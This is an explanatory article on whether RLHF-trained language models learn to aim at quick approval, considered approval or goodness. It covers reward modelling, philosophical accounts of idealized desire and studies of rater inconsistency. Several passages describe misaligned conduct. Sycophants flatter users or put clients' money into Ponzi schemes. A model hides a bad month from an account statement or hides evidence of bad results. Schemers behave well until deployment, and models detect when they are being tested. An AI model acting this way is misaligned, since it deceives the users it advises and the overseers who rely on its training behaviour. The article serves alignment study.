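# Approval on reflection as the goal learned from human feedback

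## What a model trained on human ratings could come to aim at

Approval on reflection is the approval a person would give an answer after thinking it over carefully. In AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, the phrase names one hypothesis about what language models trained on human ratings could come to aim at. Such a model could aim at high ratings, however it gets them, or at what is actually good for the people it answers. The hypothesis is that it aims at something in between, choosing the answers its raters would endorse if they had the time and information to judge well. The difference between these aims matters most when raters are hurried, flattered or unfamiliar with the subject.

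### How ratings become a training signal

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and that will therefore reproduce whatever the text contains, including abuse. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) describes four further steps. First, people rank different answers to the same prompt. Second, if several people ranked the same answers, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts human ratings and can score any answer, including answers no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

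Human ratings record little about the judgments behind them. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names the scattering of short wavelengths by molecules in the air, and the other trails off into light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks the better one, and the data records only that choice. It doesn't include why he made it, how long he looked, or whether he would stand by it tomorrow.

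To turn picks into scores, developers need some assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each answer $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad r_i = \ln p_i .$$

The score $r_i$ is the strength on a logarithmic scale. It can take any value, which makes it a suitable output for a neural network. Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, while an answer with a lead of 1 wins about 73% and one with a lead of 2 wins about 88%. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A single score therefore doesn't show whether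 an answer is good.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded picks come out as probable as possible. For each pair, with $c$ the chosen answer and $d$ the rejected one, the procedure lowers the loss

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_d)}} ,$$

which is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin and grows when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round.

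The language model then trains against the reward model. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, the quantity to maximize is

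$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have moved apart and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If training pushes too hard against it, Lambert warns, the scores keep climbing while the answers get worse.

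For InstructGPT, the template for the early recipes, OpenAI used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and that recipes mix ratings with automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics. Developers still rely on ratings where no such check exists. *Lecture 8* of the same course gives the examples of judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Much personal advice can't be checked automatically either.

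The Bradley–Terry model treats raters' picks as noisy measurements of the answers' underlying strengths. Ordinary noise averages out over many ratings, so one tired rater clicking the wrong button has little effect. But strength here means only whatever wins comparisons. If raters regularly prefer the more confident of two answers, confidence is part of strength, and more ratings only measure that preference more precisely. A mistake that raters make in a consistent direction like this is called a systematic rater error.

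### Three candidate targets

A model's learned target is what its choices aim at after training, which may differ from what its trainers intended. Saying that a model aims at a target means only that its answers are the ones we would expect if it were choosing them to reach that target. The model doesn't need to have wishes or a goal written down inside it.

Quick approval is the rating a person gives with the time and information they have when asked. Considered approval, or approval on reflection, is the rating the same person would give after careful reflection. Goodness is what is actually best, whether or not any rater would ever recognize it.

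Take an invented case. A retiree asks a model whether he should put all his savings in one fund, and he also rates the reply. The model could answer with a cheerful yes: the fund has done splendidly, and one fund is easy to look after. It could give a balanced comparison of one fund with several, including the fees and what each arrangement would have lost in a bad year. Or it could advise him to spend a good part of the money on an annuity, which pays an income for life, because he may well live to ninety-five and outlast his savings. Suppose the annuity advice is sound. Suppose too that his father and both his uncles died at seventy, and that however long he thinks about it, he never quite believes in the ninety-five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replies might score like this:

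| Reply | Quick approval | Considered approval | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Balanced comparison | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Annuity advice | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

A model that aims at quick approval cheerfully says yes, one that aims at considered approval gives the balanced comparison, and one that aims at goodness recommends the annuity.

The Bradley–Terry formula works equally well with either column, so it can't be used to choose between them. With the quick-approval numbers as strengths, the cheerful yes beats the balanced comparison with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. With the considered-approval numbers, it wins with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. Which column the reward model ends up approximating depends on how the retiree was thinking when he compared the replies.

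In this example, considered approval leads to a reply with a goodness of 0.8, close to the 0.95 of the best available reply and far above the 0.2 of the cheerful yes. This result depends on the invented numbers. The definition allows a person's considered approval to be worse than his first reaction, as when he spends a week talking himself into a bad idea.

Since the money is the retiree's own, we can also ask whether goodness is separate from his considered approval at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles that ratings can play. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. They can serve as evidence about some fact, in which case a rater can be wrong. Or the raters can have authority, so that their verdict gives developers a reason to act whether or not it matches some correct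 answer. The retiree's odds of reaching ninety-five are a matter of evidence, so there his considered approval can differ from what is good. How much he minds leaving nothing to his children looks more like a matter on which he has authority, and it is hard to say what goodness would be on that point beyond what he would settle on after thinking about it. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has authority merely for being a rater, which seems right for a contractor comparing chatbot answers, but a man deciding about his own savings has a better claim to it.

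### Why behavior in training leaves the question open

For most questions, a model would give the same answer whichever of the three targets it had. If the retiree asks what annual fee the fund charges, the correct figure is the best answer whether judged by quick approval, considered approval or goodness. A training set made up of such questions would reward a model equally for having any of the three targets.

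In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra illustrates the problem with "thneebs," a made-up kind of object. Every thneeb in the training pictures is red and has the same shape. Asked to choose between a red object of another shape and an object of the right shape in another color, most people would go by shape. Researchers have found that neural networks usually go by color. Both rules fit every training picture, so once a network has learned the color rule, little in training pushes it toward the shape rule. Cotra insists that this is not a malfunction, since the training data allowed both rules even though the trainers had only one in mind.

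Paul Christiano's post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) raises the same worry about honesty. If developers train a model only on questions where they are confident of the answer, it may learn to answer as truthfully as it can, or it may learn to predict what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers during training but different answers later, on questions where people are mistaken. Christiano wrote that he had traditionally avoided this way of training, largely because he feared it would produce a model that predicts what people would say.

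On some training questions, a model's answer would depend on which target it had learned. Cotra's later essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes evaluators who give reward when they *believe* an answer is truthful or helpful, so their mistakes affect the reward and may push training toward quick approval. But developers have trouble finding such questions and using them as a test, because to catch a model that aims at quick approval, they need to know what the rater would think after careful reflection, which takes a lot of time. The post *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* gives the example of a system that predicts how a person would answer a question after ten weeks of thought, when its designers can only check periods shorter than two weeks. They have to hope that success on the short periods carries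 over to the long one.

Separating considered approval from goodness is harder still. The retiree could not find the difference however long he thought, so somebody else has to know better than he ever would. In practice, good behavior on a purpose-built test is also weaker evidence than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they did a year earlier.

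*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that differences training doesn't reveal matter because very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release. Suppose two models both flatter the retiree. If one does it out of a narrow habit that happened to score well, it will probably keep doing roughly that. If the other aims at the approval itself, it has a reason to find new ways of getting it once it can do more than talk, such as leaving a bad month off his account statement.

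### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra's 2021 post uses an analogy to describe three kinds of model that training could produce. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without references and using only tests the child can devise. Three types of candidate can pass those tests. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to make the child happy in the short term, or to satisfy the letter of the instructions. Schemers have their own plans and behave well until they have the job.

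Sycophants aim at quick approval. One of Cotra's examples is a financial advisor model that earns approval when its customers seem to make a lot of money and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look superb. Saints roughly aim at goodness, but Cotra also describes a saint model as having exactly the goals its trainers would like it to have, and trainers who thought hard about that might well settle for considered approval. Schemers have none of the three targets. They seek approval for as long as it keeps them in place, so a schemer might give the retiree any of the three replies in training, depending on which it expected the trainers to reward.

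A model that aims at considered approval doesn't fit this classification. It would avoid the Ponzi scheme, because a customer who understood the scheme would reject it, but it would also stop short of the annuity. It most resembles a sycophant that aims at later ratings. Cotra expects that people will sometimes discover bad results and lower their ratings, and is unsure whether this would turn a sycophant into a saint or just teach it to hide the evidence. But a late rating is still one that somebody actually gives, based on the facts they have by then, so it stays high if the customer never finds out where his money went. On careful reflection he would not approve, provided that this reflection includes the facts and that the model has not already persuaded him to approve.

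Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) offers a different division, into three families of motivation that would all do well in training. Fitness-seekers want influence over the model's behavior after release, or something that leads fairly directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want that influence as a means to some further end. Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior. Cotra's sycophant is closest to a fitness-seeker, but the kludge is the more useful addition because a real model may have no single target. It might seek quick approval when someone shows it a poem and considered approval when someone asks about a drug dose. The phrase "the learned target" would then be a possibly poor summary of many tendencies.

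### Whose reflection, and who chose the target

In considered approval, the rater does the reflecting. A capable enough model might also reflect on its own motives and revise them, which is a separate process. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its account of how training shapes motives leaves this process out, and adds that it might turn out to be the dominant cause of what AI systems are motivated to do. A model that started out aiming at the retiree's considered approval could reason its way to a different aim, or one that started with a different aim could reason its way to deferring to him. Neither change would alter what the retiree would conclude about the fund on reflection.

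A target that designers specify is also different from one that training instills. Christiano's approval-directed agent is a proposed design for an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. The hypothesis about RLHF concerns what a model learns from training. Developers write a loss, a penalty and some instructions for raters, and a model could acquire considered approval as a target even if none of these mention it, much as the network in Cotra's example acquired redness. A model can just as easily fail to acquire that target when developers do specify it. They can tell raters to take their time, put considered approval into the model's written guidelines, and still end up with a model that gives the cheerful yes whenever the retiree seems to be in a hurry.

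## What "on reflection" can mean

The retiree preferred the balanced comparison to the annuity advice once he had thought it over, but the example gave almost no detail about how he did so. He might have thought for an evening or a month, alone or with an actuary's help. A reflection procedure is the time, information, help and conditions under which somebody thinks, and the reflecting rater is the person, real or hypothetical, who does the thinking. A different procedure can lead the same person to approve of a different reply. Considered approval is therefore a family of targets, one for each procedure, and saying that a model aims at considered approval doesn't specify which one.

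### The choices inside a reflection procedure

Most obviously, "on reflection" can mean after more time to think. Christiano's post *Approval directed agents*, which describes the AI design mentioned earlier, imagines asking a rater how good an action is and giving him "a few hours" to answer. It also allows the hypothetical rater very long periods, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. With a few extra hours, the rater will mostly catch mistakes, but over a few extra centuries he might change so much that he is effectively a different person.

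Extra knowledge can do harm if the rater uses it carelessly. Christiano imagines an AI system that puts the chance of a bridge collapsing at 1% and believes that its rater knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the rater gives 1 to whichever action is best given what he knows and 0 to any other. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the system drives across, although a shorter trip isn't worth a 1% chance of ending up in the river. Christiano suggests that the rater should judge the action by what was reasonable beforehand, or punish a collapse much more heavily than needless caution. If needless caution still earned 0.995, staying put would have an expected rating of about 0.995, higher than the 0.99 for driving across.

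Helpers add facts and also decide which ones come up first. A daughter who hopes to inherit will raise different facts than a doctor will, even if neither lies. If the helper is the model that wrote the reply, it can influence how its own work is judged.

Reflection also has to leave some of the rater's values in place, or the resulting approval would no longer be the rater's. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail and also wishes that she didn't. A procedure that removes the desires a person disowns would produce a kinder Harriet. But Carlsmith points out that both wishes are just desires, and it isn't obvious why her desire about the other desire should take priority. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Smith's *The Moral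 Problem* (1994). Smith argues that if reasons come from desires, there is no ground for going by a person's desires about her desires instead of by whichever desire is stronger.

Finally, there may be several raters. Suppose the retiree's wife and daughter also reflect. He rates the balanced comparison 0.8 and the annuity advice 0.7. His wife, who expects to outlive him, rates them 0.5 and 0.95, and his daughter rates them 0.6 and 0.5. The balanced comparison wins a majority vote two to one, but the annuity advice has the higher average rating, 0.72 to 0.63. Even after all three have finished reflecting, the family has no verdict until someone chooses a rule for combining their ratings.

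The table shows how the retiree's own approval might vary with the procedure, again with invented numbers. The top row repeats his considered approval from before.

| How he reflects | Cheerful yes | Balanced comparison | Annuity advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evening alone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| An evening with a doctor, who explains why his father's illness is now treatable | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| An evening with his daughter, who hopes to inherit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
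| A month on an internet forum for admirers of the fund | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Most people would hesitate to call his month on the forum "reflection". Yet it gave him more time, information and company than the evening alone, and perhaps nothing he read there was false. To exclude it, we need to say what makes a procedure good.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers have long specified such procedures, usually to try to explain what makes something good or right. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an ethical statement is true if an ideal observer would react in a certain way to the thing it describes. According to an online summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no stake in the matter and no passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the definition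 from being circular, since an observer who already knew what was right couldn't help explain what makes it right. But Firth's observer is nobody in particular, which makes it a strange judge of one man's savings, because it could consider his tastes only as facts about somebody else.

Richard Brandt asks what the actual person would want if she were better informed. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he counts a desire as rational if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information in "an ideally vivid way". In the process he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly calls the facts to mind at suitable moments, and some of her desires fade. The retiree's distaste for annuities, for example, may go back to his father's death at seventy. Brandt's test makes it irrational if exposure to the survival tables would remove it, and rational otherwise.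 *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this is conditioning and not deliberation, and that it separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones without telling us which are rational. Brandt's test also leaves open what "vivid" means, which matters because a photograph of a care home and a table of survival rates may both be accurate about old age and yet could lead a man to want different things.

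The informed self acts as an adviser in Railton's *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), a collection that includes his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no defects in reasoning from ends to means. Asked what he would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position, Lonnie-Plus says clear fluids.

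Asking for advice avoids what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) gives as the reason for Railton's design. Making a person better informed can change the facts we were asking about. If the retiree knew every fee in the market, he would have no use for a reply that explains fees, so if we asked which reply he would like to receive, he might pick the shortest. But he doesn't know every fee, so he still needs the explanation. Considered approval of an answer ought to work like Railton's advice, with the reflecting rater judging on behalf of the person who asked, given what that person actually knows.

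Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self can reasonably want the ordinary self to want something only if the informed self could reliably convey the necessary information. If nobody could convince the retiree that he will live to ninety-five, it is doubtful that his informed self should want him to want the annuity.

For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows those facts, but his advice isn't what makes them good. Lonnie comes to want clear fluids without any reflection. He happens on a shop selling 7-Up, drinks several bottles, feels better, and over later trips acquires a taste for clear drinks when he is ill. Railton thinks experience often brings people's wants closer to their interests, though not reliably. Smith's *The Moral Problem*,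 which Sobel lists among comparable accounts, concerns a person's reasons for action instead of her good. Sobel suggests Smith may idealize because someone with accurate information is more rational.

### Whether one person could hold all the information

Between 1988 and 1995 David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published an article arguing that full-information accounts may require something impossible. Sobel recalls that they all doubted whether anyone could have a perfect forecast, emotional as well as factual, of every life she could lead. In his own example, a person comparing all the first kisses she might have would need to know what each is like as a first kiss. After the first few she can no longer find out, because the earlier kisses change how she experiences the later ones.

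Rosati also questioned whether a fully informed self would have any authority over the ordinary one. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. People also have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these can conflict with their current motives. Rosati argues that the full-information account identifies people with their current motives, so it can't properly address questions about who to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting personal ideals among a person's motives.

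Defenders can also require less information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. That is about enough for the retiree, who has to compare three replies and doesn't need to have lived through every possible old age. The objection is much stronger when somebody has to choose among whole lives. Sobel conceded in 2009 that serious criticisms remained, including his own, but he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

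### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's article "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a different difficulty, which Sobel describes and tries to answer. It makes sense to charge your watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, no reading could be wrong, and you would lose this reason for charging the battery. Enoch thinks that people who say our desires make things good for us similarly lack this reason for improving the desires. They have a natural reason to go by a person's actual desires, but doing so gives absurd results. Going by improved desires gives better results, but then the improvement looks as if it was chosen to produce the answers they already wanted. Enoch exempts theories that openly aim to revise our ordinary idea of value.

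Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel also quotes, objects that many idealizations are possible and that we can't choose among them without looking at the results, which requires some independent standard. Other philosophers would do without idealization altogether. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as arguing that an account of welfare doesn't need it.

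Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavor someone likes best, we would have her clear her palate between samples, make sure she is about equally hungry for each, and vary the order. We can tell that these steps are improvements without knowing which flavor will win, because they give her a more accurate idea of what each is like. Sobel argues that informed desires get their authority in the same way. A desire that depends on a false picture of something isn't quite a desire for that thing as it is.

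This seems right but incomplete. It gives us a reason to exclude the month on the forum, if the retiree comes away with a false idea of the fund's risks, and a reason to include the doctor. But the retiree could have an accurate picture of his own comfort and of his children's inheritance and still not know how to trade one against the other, and Sobel's test doesn't help with that choice.

The hypothesis about models trained on ratings could be true even if Enoch is right. A model could aim at the retiree's considered approval whether that approval makes a reply good or merely tends to indicate that it is good. If there is an independent fact about what is good for him, improving his judgment makes sense for the same reason as charging the watch. Ripstein's problem still applies, because the model has to aim at the result of some particular procedure.

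### Reflections that end in different places

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her reflection include reading it? Before reading it she may call it brainwashing, and afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. One proposed test is to be suspicious of any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, as when an orator can convince people of anything. But the novel may work because of what it contains. Many attachments that nobody objects to would also fail the test. For example, people grow attached to the town they grew up in, and would have done so whichever town it was.

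Even if we let her read everything, the order might matter. Think of each book as a function that takes a reader's values and returns changed ones. If $f$ is the egoist novel, $g$ is a book about famine and $v$ is the values she starts with, nothing guarantees that

$$g(f(v)) = f(g(v)).$$

She might read the book about famine first and then find the novel's hero repellent. Or she might read the novel first and then read the famine book mainly for its tips on storing food. She reads the same two books either way, but her reactions depend on the order. This is path dependence, and it means that "what she would think with full information" may have several answers.

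Asking the reader which order she prefers may not settle the question, because she may be torn about that too. Carlsmith adds that she could be wrong about it, as someone who is happy to stare at hypnotic patterns might be. Asking what she would prefer after reflecting requires a reflection procedure, which is what we were trying to choose. Requiring a procedure that people who have gone through it would endorse doesn't help either, since the reader whom the novel turned into an egoist is very glad to have read it.

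More information makes the difficulty worse in one respect. Carlsmith doubts that anything like a human being could have full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons he can't explain to anyone with a smaller brain. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and he has no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something wonderful or gone wrong. He puts more trust in an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and has endless patience but isn't much cleverer than he is.

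Nobody has shown that most sensible procedures lead to similar values in the end, though Carlsmith allows that they might. He says more in favor of tolerating some vagueness. His possible selves may disagree about a great deal, but it seems unlikely that many of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A commenter on the essay suggests moving in small steps, each approved from the standpoint of the one before, and fixing the most urgent and obvious problems first. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. The commenter also warns that the easy steps soon run out, and that even those involve value judgments.

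In the end, Carlsmith treats his idealized selves as advisers and says he has to decide now how much to listen to them. That may be good advice for a person, but it doesn't specify a goal for a model to learn.

### A few hours at a desk

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano raises a more practical worry, that thinking for a very long time, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He considers this a particularly severe problem for another of his proposals, which relied on what he calls "a truly outlandish process of reflection".

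He therefore prefers to ask what he would say after a few hours, perhaps spent at his desk under normal conditions. This leaves less time for unexpected lines of thought and makes the result much easier to predict. The retiree's evening alone is this kind of short reflection. It probably won't give the retiree new values, but it also won't rid him of the idea that he will die at seventy.

How much a short procedure loses depends on what the rater has to judge. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano contrasts judging a whole possible future with judging a single action. The future might span billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, so judging it would take extreme reflection. He argues that to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the rater needs to know only what the system knows. If the system must choose between two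 boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the rater only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, using at least the system's evidence and thinking for at least as long.

That is a much smaller job, but it grows with the amount of information the system can draw on. A model that has processed thousands of annuity contracts can draw on more information about them than the retiree could absorb in a month. Christiano discusses having AI systems help the rater, in interactions lasting perhaps a week, and calls it a big open question whether this would leave people well enough informed. A shorter procedure makes the rater more likely to keep his present values, but it also means he has to judge more without understanding.

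### When there is a determinate answer

We can get some definite answers without settling on a single procedure. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of procedures that we are willing to count as reflection, and let $A_P(y)$ be the approval the rater would give to reply $y$ after procedure $P$. Then reply $y$ determinately beats reply $z$ if

$$A_P(y) > A_P(z) \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

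By this standard, the balanced comparison and the annuity advice both determinately beat the cheerful yes across the retiree's three evenings, because he rates the yes lowest whether he is alone, with the doctor or with his daughter. Neither the comparison nor the annuity advice determinately beats the other, because the doctor's visit reverses their order. If we also count the month on the forum, no reply determinately beats any other.

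Procedures will tend to agree when a question depends on a fact that any decent procedure would uncover, such as the fund's annual fee, or when one reply goes against something the rater firmly cares about. They are likely to disagree when he has to weigh two things that matter to him about equally, because something as small as his daughter coming to dinner may then change his answer. On a question like that, two models that both aim at his considered approval could give him different advice if each uses a different reasonable procedure.

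## How far recorded ratings match considered judgments

A model can learn from ratings to aim at considered approval only if the ratings reflect considered approval to some degree. Ideally, researchers would test this by having the same people rate the same answers twice, first quickly, as usual, and then after spending a few hours studying the facts and debating the answers with someone. That is expensive, so the recent evidence comes mostly from cheaper substitutes. Researchers ask the same question again some days later, look at what people say after acting on a model's advice, or compare ratings with what the raters say they value.

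### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Sometimes a rater has no opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on several political issues, people who answered the same survey question months apart gave close to random answers. They seemed to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings of AI answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, like those in Converse's surveys, are at one end and carry no information about what the rater values. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, are in the middle and carry some information. If a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75% of settings, he has a weak preference for A, and training on it may be reasonable. Genuine preferences are at the other end. They persist over time,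 survive a change of wording and predict what the person does. Some ratings also come from misreading the task, and the researchers call these measurement artifacts.

A genuine preference in this sense may still differ from considered approval. The retiree might prefer the cheerful yes every morning for a month, however the question is worded, and back his rating with money, yet not approve of that answer on reflection.

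The paper takes its evidence from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and scored their answers from 1 to 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored closely similar material twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same answer both times. In the other 71 the answers differed, so the gap in scores may reflect a preference for one answer rather than inconsistency.

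The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could fairly see as balanced or as evasive. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or simple factual questions, where people's considered views matter little. The constructed preferences are more worrying because they concerned questions of opinion and value.

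Ratings can also change with a request's wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, one researcher judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and a 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. The exact percentage depends partly on the researcher's judgment of which requests were equivalent.

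### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's best-known result concerns majority votes on harm. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm, the researchers compared how much that person's ratings varied within the theme with how much they would vary in a random handful of the person's ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random selection}} .$$

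A value near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied. When the researchers kept only the more consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. According to the abstract, this filtering also shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. But in the detailed analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves, with the consistent raters seeing more harm. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that gap.

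In simulated votes among five raters at a time, 17 requests changed verdict when the panel came only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when it came only from the inconsistent half. Requests with ratings near the cutoff of 50 can easily flip either way. These results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent raters' labels are more considered.

The measure itself is also questionable, because it could count a careful rater as inconsistent. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. PluriHarms includes one request for a description of children teasing a stray cat and another for a graphic account of them abusing it over several days. A rater who gives the first a 40 and the second a 95 adds to his variance within the theme, while one who gives both a 95 does not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better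 reward model.

### Why consistency isn't proof

Consistent ratings are some evidence of considered judgment, because a person with a settled view will usually give the same answer when asked again, and a person clicking at random often won't. But a systematic error, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply even when it is worse, produces equally consistent ratings.

Suppose that 40% of raters' picks come from considered views, 30% from such a habit and 30% from mental coin tosses. Suppose also that on each repeat, a considered view or a habit reproduces the first pick 95% of the time, and a coin toss does so half the time. Among the picks that survive five repeats in a row, coin tosses make up only about 2%. Considered views have risen to 56%, but habits have risen too, to 42%. After $n$ repeats, the ratio between them is

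$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95^n}{0.3 \times 0.95^n} = \frac{4}{3},$$

which doesn't depend on $n$. To separate them, a researcher has to change something that affects only one of them, for instance by padding the worse answer with empty sentences.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that raters may interpret the same term differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If each rates consistently, repeating the ratings will not reveal that they are answering different questions. The paper suggests interviewing raters about how they understood the instructions, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently for different groups.

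Inconsistency is just as ambiguous. If the retiree likes the cheerful yes on Monday, then reads about the fund's fees and dislikes that answer on Thursday, Thursday's rating is the better guide to his considered approval. A filter that removes people who change their minds would remove some who did so because they had thought more carefully.

### Asking again after days or years

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, try to distinguish the two kinds of change. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time,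 depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

People who took longer to answer gave less stable answers, even after the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each comparison, so a stable answer isn't necessarily a carefully considered one. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and the researchers can't fully explain why. Someone who starts by weighing eight features and ends up using only the waiting list may have worked out what they think is fair, or may have lost interest. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from working out what is fair and ignore those that come from losing interest, but they argue that developers can't tell these apart from choices alone. The researchers didn't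 give participants new evidence or have them discuss the cases between sessions, so the study measures how answers drift over time more than how they change on reflection.

People seem especially likely to change their judgment when they only slightly prefer one answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Their initial "slightly better" judgments changed so often that the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test models. This check was small, but it suggests that the strength of a preference is worth recording.

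Results over a much longer gap are more encouraging. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the original raters two years later. In blind comparisons, they preferred the models trained on the old ratings to a generic one, which would be hard to explain if the ratings had been mostly noise. Training on each person's own ratings did only slightly better than training on everyone's together, so most of the preferences that lasted seem to have been shared.

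Not all of that taste looks like considered approval, though. The trained models were wordier, more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short evaluations and that the long-term effects may be harmful. Their experiment did give participants some chance to reconsider. Participants picked a favorite from four opening answers, talked with all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked them. Two minutes of conversation gives a rater more evidence about a model, but it also exposes the rater to more flattery if the model is sycophantic.

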